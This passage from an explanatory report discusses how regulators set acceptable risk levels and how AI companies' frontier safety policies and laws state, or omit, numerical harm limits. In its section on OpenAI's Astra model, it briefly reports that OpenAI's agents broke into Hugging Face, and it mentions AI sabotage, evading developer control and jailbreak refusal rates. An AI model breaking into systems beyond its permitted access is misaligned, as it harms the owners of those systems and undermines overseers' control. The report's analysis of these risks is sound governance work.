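A company can't use engineering to decide whether one accident in 10,000 years is rare enough. When the accident in question is a burst vessel, workers and neighbours bear much of the danger, while the company earns the plant's profits. The same problem arises with the purchasing agent. The board may choose to risk $1 million of the company's money, but a worker injured by a weak bolt and a supplier whose bank details leak have no say in that choice.

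According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mostly set acceptable risk levels by inferring them from risks people already take, copying them from other industries, or weighing costs against benefits.

### Risks that people already take

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk by comparing the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as hunting, flying and using electricity with their benefits. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit could make eight times the risk acceptable.

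Starr counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used that figure to judge nuclear plants. This assumes that society had agreed to those deaths, but people may not have known about them or had a safer source of electricity. Starr conceded that counting deaths was only a first step, and that a fuller analysis would include disabilities and other harms.

Surveys are another way to find out what people accept, as *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) points out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of a US civic group, the League of Women Voters, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, which contradicts the idea that people accept whatever risks they live with. They would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities, but how much more depended on factors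 such as whether people chose the risk, whether they could control it and how much they dreaded it.

Seventy-six members of one group can't set an acceptable level of risk for a whole society, but their answers show why a level accepted for one activity may not apply to another. Accepting the risk of driving to work does not mean accepting an equal risk of dying in a biological attack planned with an AI model.

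### Bands of individual risk

Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes explicit figures for acceptable risk. Its report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes three approaches to regulating risk and a problem with relying on each alone. Giving everyone a right to a certain level of protection can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper bound on risk. Requiring the best available technology would force furniture makers to keep their factories as clean as drug factories.

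HSE combines the three in a system of bands.

| Yearly risk of death for one person | HSE's position |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

In the middle band, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 1,000 people near a plant each have a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000, and a safeguard would cut it to 1 in 50,000. The safeguard would prevent an average of 0.03 deaths a year. If the regulator values preventing a death at $2 million, the benefit is $60,000 a year. If the safeguard cost $100,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company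 would probably still have to install it. The company could refuse if the cost were $5 million a year. Between those figures, the answer is less clear. Koessler and colleagues report that critics call the principle vague and blame it for excessive caution.

HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in British farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction. The risk in the first group could have risen to about 13 times that level before it reached the limit for workers.

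Public concern can matter more than the measured risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activities, even though the risk of death had historically been low. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took this as evidence that society expects very high standards from organisations that look after young people.

Limits on individual risk can also allow a large total harm when many people are exposed. If an AI service had a billion users and gave each a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, it would kill about 1,000 people a year, although each user's risk would be at the limit of "broadly acceptable". HSE notes that the public may reject the total of many small risks.

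### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. For a single major industrial site, it proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

The figure comes from a judgement about the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. HSE had studied the installations, and Parliament discussed the reports. After improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE turned that judgement into a general criterion using an FN-curve, which resembles Farmer's curve for reactors but shows how often accidents kill *N* or more people.

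The criterion therefore generalises from a political decision about one site. HSE says it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Other authorities have chosen very different levels. The Dutch nuclear rule described earlier is 500 times stricter than this criterion, allowing an accident with 50 deaths only once in 2.5 million years.

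A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that acceptable yearly probabilities for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million, under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. Differences in benefits and in the cost of safety may explain part of this 100,000-fold gap, but AI regulators have no agreed figure to adopt.

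The cost of acting also affects how strictly HSE applies its criteria. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. HSE explains that refusing permission for new houses is relatively cheap, whereas making existing sites safer can be expensive. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, says that judgements about disproportionate cost should take into account the possibility of many people dying at once. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, which matter only because many people could die together. HSE asks companies to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily.

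### Limits borrowed from other risks

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals for nuclear plants by comparing their risks with everyday ones. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal allowed a risk of 5 in 10 million a year. A second goal set the same 0.1% limit for cancer deaths among people within 10 miles of a plant. A 1983 version had used 50 miles. The NRC also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor.

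A limit set as a share of background risk is easy to explain, but someone still has to choose the share. If 100 technologies each added 0.1%, the total risk of accidental death would rise by 10%. A reactor's permitted risk would also double if other accidents became twice as common, even though the reactor would bring no extra benefit. The goals cover only deaths. The Fukushima accident caused no prompt radiation deaths, but it forced more than 100,000 people from their homes.

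The US limits the expected casualties from each rocket launch to 1 in 10,000. Regulators calculate this figure by multiplying the probability of each possible accident by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure, then adding the results. A launch could therefore have a 1-in-10,000 chance of harming one person or a one-in-a-million chance of harming 100.

A limit per launch lets an operator check each launch separately, but it does not cap the number of casualties per year, just as a limit per order does not cap the purchasing agent's yearly total. With 10,000 launches a year, each at the limit, the public should expect one casualty a year.

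Koessler and colleagues explain that shipping regulators worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death, using airlines' revenue to estimate the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Unlike a fixed limit such as one in a million, this method accounts for benefits. It would suit AI less well, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific advance that many other people use.

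### As safe as a human driver

The obvious benchmark for self-driving cars is the human drivers they replace. Being as safe as a careful driver is a much stricter standard than being safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the stricter goal that self-driving cars be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

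Suppose average drivers cause 12 deaths per billion miles and careful drivers cause 6. A self-driving car that causes 10 would be safer than the average driver. It would save many lives if only the worst drivers switched to it, but each careful driver who switched would cause two-thirds more deaths per mile.

An AI system can also reduce average harm while shifting risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year, while self-driving cars would kill 40 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half, and pedestrians would get none of the convenience of riding in them.

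Some safety rules allow a new risk in exchange for a reduction in other risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere offsets it. European transport regulation has a similar rule that a new system should be at least as good overall as existing ones.

A regulator could instead require that no group becomes less safe. In this example, that would keep the cars off the road until they could detect pedestrians better, and 30 more people would die for each year of delay. Whether to accept those deaths is a moral question that can't be answered from the average. A similar question could arise if the purchasing agent reduced total losses but shifted more of them onto small suppliers.

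Comparing an AI system with humans has the practical advantage of being possible even when nobody knows the right answers, and *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a method. Outcomes may take years to appear or cost too much to check, and people may consider an old process safe only by convention. The company may not know how much its human buyers' mistakes cost each year, but it can still give the agent and the buyers the same orders and examine where their decisions differ.

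### Absolute or marginal limits for AI

A human benchmark is one kind of marginal limit, because it counts only the harm that a system adds to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls the marginal approach generally sensible and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, the total amount. An absolute limit can include harm that the system didn't cause. If cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, total losses would exceed a $100 billion limit before a new model was released.

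The choice of baseline can undo this advantage. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of AI companies' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. The second kind of baseline moves with each release, so it permits the same gradual growth in harm as comparing each purchasing agent with its predecessor. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

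Some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. They reason that criminals could use the competitor's model anyway. *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post, calls marginal risk arguments like this an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. The post gives the example of a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and raises the question of whether the existence of other dangerous laboratories would excuse it.

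The risk from competitors' AI systems can partly excuse the risk from a new one if the new system would add little to the total. This may be the case for misuse, since a criminal may need only one capable model. The excuse is much weaker for systems that might escape control or fail by accident, because each one adds its own risk. Similarly, if one laboratory has a 1% monthly chance of causing a pandemic, a second with the same security would raise the chance to 1.99%, so the first laboratory's existence excuses almost none of the second's risk.

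A small marginal risk can be part of a very large total risk. To adapt an example from the discussion of the post, suppose three companies each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. If one company withdrew, the chance would fall only to 96%, so each company could truthfully say that it adds just 3.2 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

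Models that anyone can download make the problem worse, because their developers can't withdraw them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that companies should not justify such releases by comparing them with their own earlier ones, a practice it calls a "slippery slope". It recommends comparing models with ordinary tools such as internet searches, but adds that an existing danger can't justify a similar one from AI.

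If the marginal limit used a fixed baseline from before modern AI, it would avoid most of this drift, and companies still would not be blamed for older harms. It would not limit the combined harm from many companies, because each could use its full allowance. Limiting the combined harm requires a limit on the total, which no single company can enforce or even measure.

### Who should set the level?

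In British process industries, elected representatives decide how much harm is acceptable. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* observes that one group may benefit from a plant while another bears the harm, so their private judgements can conflict. Parliament therefore sets the framework, with advice from experts and from those who may benefit or be harmed, and empowers the Health and Safety Executive to enforce it. In US aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note that the regulator, rather than the manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable.

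AI companies have largely set their own limits on acceptable harm. They understand their systems best, but they profit from releasing them and don't bear most of the harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The paper concludes that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk society accepts, because competition tempts companies to cut corners and society bears the combined risk from all of them. It also warns that companies could gain undue influence over regulators and auditors.

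The Berkeley paper likewise argues that industry can't set tolerances alone. It points out that damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic for a poorer one. National regulators face the same problem, because a model that one government approves can cause harm in another country.

Experts don't want governments to decide alone either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These were the average answers on who should set thresholds.

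| Who should set them | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Of all 98 statements, the experts agreed least with the one that would leave the decision to companies alone. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks (1.44). They supported input from the general public (0.66) less than input from academics (1.43), and some doubted that the public had enough technical knowledge.

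Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) faced the same doubt about nuclear power. It recalled that many experts thought risk figures were too difficult for most people to understand, and that some expected public discussion only to provoke objections. HSE decided that people should have an accurate account of major industrial risks anyway. Estimating a risk takes technical knowledge, but people don't need that knowledge to say whether they would accept the risk in return for a given benefit.

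### Are numbers premature?

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Setting a figure in advance would also make it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, so waiting to set a figure doesn't avoid the decision.

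The argument against setting numerical limits now is that nobody can reliably tell whether a system meets them. A strict limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates, and the uncertainty makes this possible. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not determine them. The surveyed experts were evenly balanced on whether breaking a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00).

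The surveyed experts supported something like HSE's bands, with a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a lower level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty between the two to add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). They had no clear view on using the risks people take in daily life to set the levels (−0.02), and mildly favoured using expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis. But they rated only their agreement with statements, so the survey doesn't show whether they would put the unacceptable level at 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

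Proposals often omit the figures too. The Berkeley paper calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, but most of its own are qualitative, such as a model being "substantially more useful" than existing sources for planning a biological attack. Its illustration of how to make thresholds more precise uses *x*% and *y*% in place of figures. Caputo and colleagues give an example with numbers, in which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, but only to show what a set of tiers could look like.

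The objection that numerical limits are premature is much weaker for some harms than for others. Caputo and colleagues consider cybercrime a good candidate for such limits, because there is a long record of it, organisations already report incidents, and small AI-assisted attacks will probably appear before large ones. A regulator could choose a figure, compare it with yearly losses and revise it. For biological attacks, the regulator could still state what probability society would tolerate and use that to decide which capabilities need stronger safeguards. But it could not check the result against experience, so an error of a factor of 100 might go unnoticed.

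The history of Canvey Island also suggests some caution about choosing a number first. Ministers had an estimate of the risk from a particular site before they judged that risk just tolerable, and the general figure came afterwards. AI regulators who started with a number would know less about what meeting it required companies to give up.

Regulators can act before they set a numerical limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive starts by expecting companies to follow established good practice, whatever their risk estimates, though good practice for AI is still unsettled. When the regulator can't find a control it trusts, it may support a ban. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was so hard to control.

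## What limits do AI companies and laws state today?

The largest AI companies have published policies on catastrophic risk, and California, New York and the European Union have rules that rely on such policies. Most of these documents specify a severity of harm, and some describe precisely which model capabilities require the developer to add safeguards. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not commit to a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

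### What triggers action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

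OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development and promises to halt development until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards suffice, and the company's leaders make the final decision. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

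Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth, which includes numbers, covers AI that automates research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. If effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) normally grew ninefold each year, doubling the pace would mean growth of about 81-fold a year.

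These numbers measure how fast research goes. For the harm that might follow, Anthropic asks for a "strong argument", for example that using or stealing the model will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It gives no figure for "strong" or "significantly".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on "critical capability levels". In April 2026 the company added a second set, "tracked capability levels", in some domains. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The September 2025 version of the framework defined several critical levels by whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale". The company gave no figure for the expected harm or for the scale, although the wording resembles a limit on expected loss.

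| Company | Trigger | Severity named | Highest acceptable probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four capability or usage thresholds | "Catastrophic"; for new biological or chemical weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | None | Apply planned safeguards and publish the risk analysis; promise to delay only in certain situations |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | Hold back release (High) or development (Critical) until safeguards suffice |
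| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | "Severe" | None | Review a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before release |

### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, on August 7, 2026, when it decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have hacking skills at that level, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and tightened the isolation of its research computers after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

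On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. In a second test, on more recent flaws, it found and used two that nobody had known about. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later.

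Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities, and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A policy can therefore change a company's behaviour without containing a harm limit.

But an outsider could not have used OpenAI's framework to predict whether Astra would pass. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has filters and monitors to catch requests the model fails to refuse. Whether an 8.5% failure rate is low enough depends on how many attackers try, how many the other safeguards stop, how much damage the rest do, and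 how much damage is acceptable. OpenAI gives no figure for acceptable damage, so an auditor could not tell from the framework whether a refusal rate of 80% would be too low or 99% higher than necessary.

The framework also left much of the Critical standard to be written later. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026 it was still promising a revision, and in September it judged Astra against the 2025 thresholds. It described the safeguards a Critical model needs in the same announcement in which it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, although it had introduced some of them in August. By contrast, engineers choosing a safety integrity level for a valve set the permitted failure rate before they assess the valve.

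### Why a pass mark is not a harm limit

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, set numerical limits. Under its August 2025 framework, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also could not be released if it lied half the time or more on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

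Pass marks like these are specific enough for evaluators with the same test to agree on the result, which is more than most company policies achieve. But they limit answers, not harm. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted questions, and so passes. If each rewording of a question has an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tries 50 rewordings has an 87% chance of getting an answer:

1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 0.87

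The score also counts all answers equally. On a 500-question test, two models that each answer 20 questions get the same score, even if one repeats textbook chemistry and the other supplies the step that every previous attacker had failed to complete. The score stays the same whether 1,000 people use the model or a billion.

Honesty scores also don't measure harm. A purchasing agent that lied in 40% of the MASK tests would pass, but the company using it would learn little about how much money its lies might cost. To turn a pass mark into a harm limit, someone would need to estimate the harm, as Anterola and colleagues attempted to do for cybercrime.

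### Scoring the policies

In December 2025, SaferAI, the research organisation that developed the cyberattack models described earlier, graded the twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some criteria concern risk tolerance, the most risk that a company will accept. SaferAI wants companies to state this limit as a probability and a severity of harm, then link it to measurable signs of danger and to safeguards strong enough to keep the risk below the limit.

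All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best answers |
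|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks, including risk tolerance | 17% | 39% |

A company could therefore greatly improve its committees and audits by copying its competitors, but it would find much less to copy on risk tolerance. SaferAI suggests this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

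The scores partly measure how closely each policy matches SaferAI's own ideas, because the criteria follow a risk-management framework that SaferAI helped write. They also measure whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%.

Even so, the study gives a good reason for companies to state how much risk they accept. If that level is only implicit in a company's choice of safeguards, outsiders can't easily challenge it or notice when the company raises it.

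### Why companies avoid a number

Anthropic's first policy required its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective computing power away from a dangerous capability. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict such a safety margin with confidence. Anthropic (2026) admitted that one set of its tests was not designed to establish the sixfold margin and that it relied on rough predictions instead. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future.

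Anthropic has since found it harder to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its current policy, Anthropic says that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models.

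These are good reasons to distrust any company that puts the yearly risk from its model at exactly 1 in 10,000, but weaker reasons for not stating a limit. Suppose a company promised to accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, and its assessors could only place the risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The company would have to admit that it didn't know whether it was keeping its promise. Without a stated limit, it could describe the same evidence as a strong argument for safety.

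In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the probability depends on what developers and governments do. This is true, but it isn't an argument against a harm limit. Britain limits the risk of death at work because employers can reduce it. Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero, which leaves open how small they have to be.

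### From acceptable risk to relative risk

Anthropic once promised more than it does now, but it never set a numerical limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) stated a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

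In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists. One contains the safeguards it plans to apply whatever its competitors do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry. These are often stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

Anthropic's reason for changing its policy is a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint helps only if others show it too. Society cares about the total risk from all AI developers. If Anthropic paused and less careful companies continued, those companies would determine how fast AI advances, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change.

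The argument works only if Anthropic influences its competitors enough. Suppose Anthropic adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and two rivals add 2 points each, for a total of about 5%. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals became less careful without its example, they might add 2.6 points each. The total would rise to about 5.2%, so Anthropic would be right to continue. But if they added only 2.3 points each, the total would fall to about 4.6%, so stopping would make the world safer.

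Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of this influence, and Amodei's evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. He also concedes that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by being ahead. If its lead makes rivals hurry, each of them might add less than 2 points without Anthropic.

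Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. SaferAI warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

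Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. It will delay such a model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. This may be the most likely situation, and it is also the one in which the total risk would be greatest.

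The policy has some protections against abuse of the argument. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the risk analysis. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if that model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

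Anthropic can also choose to do more than it promised. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This shows that it is sometimes willing to hold back on its own. But the pause applied to release, and Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

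OpenAI has a narrower exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It may now relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it makes the minimum standard depend on the least careful company's safeguards. OpenAI also gives no figure for "meaningfully", so it decides for itself how much extra risk is too much.

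### American laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

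Britain's criterion for major industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency for accidents of that severity. SB 53 sets no such limit. A court might decide that a one-in-a-trillion risk was not "material", but the law provides little basis for deciding whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a policy explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to follow that policy, and to report serious safety incidents. It does not make a risk illegal, even if the risk clearly meets the law's definition of catastrophic. A company that honestly estimates the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 can comply, and so can one that estimates it at 1 in a million.

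The law also gives companies a reason to avoid numbers. A developer that breaks its own published policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though SaferAI says it is unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could fine a company that promised to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 if its own assessors estimated 1 in 1,000. It would be much harder to prove a violation if the company had promised only to keep the risk "acceptable".

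The definition leaves out most of the harm the purchasing agent could cause. The law requires a loss of more than $1 billion, so a $5 million loss is 200 times too small, and even the $1 billion loss falls just short. If 1,000 such agents each lost $5 million in separate incidents, the total would be $5 billion, but none of the losses would count as a catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures as California's law. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 had a higher threshold (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), but it would have prohibited a company from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. That would have been a limit on risk, though courts or regulators would have had to decide what probability was unreasonable. Later amendments replaced the prohibition with duties closer to California's.

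The companies keep their legal definitions largely separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53's figures in another document. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with such laws. The framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which is close to California's wording.

In October 2026, Anthropic also proposed similar figures to Congress in a draft federal law. The following month, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. A speed limit could be numerical, but it would cap how fast AI improves, so Congress would still have to decide how much risk to allow at that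 speed.

### The European Union asks companies to choose

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code comes closer than the American laws to requiring a harm limit. Under the Code, a company must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, decide in advance how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable, and allow a margin of safety. The company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

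The company chooses the criteria and may express the risk estimates in words instead of numbers. Companies usually define a series of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. The tiers may include estimates of risk, but they don't have to. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds appear to fit this description without including a probability.

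If a company calls a risk acceptable, the EU's AI Office can ask for its reasoning and compare the risk with what other companies accept. One company could limit the chance that its model contributes to 1,000 deaths to less than 1 in 100,000 a year, while another could choose 1 in 100 for the same harm. The Code contains no figure that would show the second limit to be too high.

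## How much testing would show that a limit holds?

A company that states a harm limit also has to show that its system stays within that limit. The most direct evidence is a record of the system working without causing the harm. But for the rarest harms, a long enough record would take too long to collect.

### The rule of three

If a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record, statisticians usually take the value of *p* at which such a record would be only 5% likely:

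(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The refund agent's safeguards stopped all 25 forbidden refunds, so its upper bound is about 3 ÷ 25, or 12%. The 13.7% given earlier is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

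The promise was that the purchasing agent would have a less than 1% chance each year of losing over $1 million more than human buyers would. Supporting this with 95% confidence takes about 300 system-years without such a loss, for example 100 agents for three years. The agent in the invented loss distribution loses at least $5 million in 2% of years. If human buyers would have avoided those losses, it has only about a 0.2% chance of passing this test.

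Showing that the $1 billion loss is rarer than 1 in 1,000 a year takes a much longer record, about 3,000 loss-free system-years, such as 300 agents running for ten years. One such loss would raise the requirement to about 4,700 system-years, and two would raise it to about 6,300. A safe agent can also fail the test by bad luck.

| True yearly chance of the $1 billion loss | Chance of 3,000 loss-free system-years |
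|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

An agent twice as safe as the limit requires would therefore usually fail the test. The company can expect a clean record only if the agent is many times safer than required.

For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to fly that many hours.

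### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

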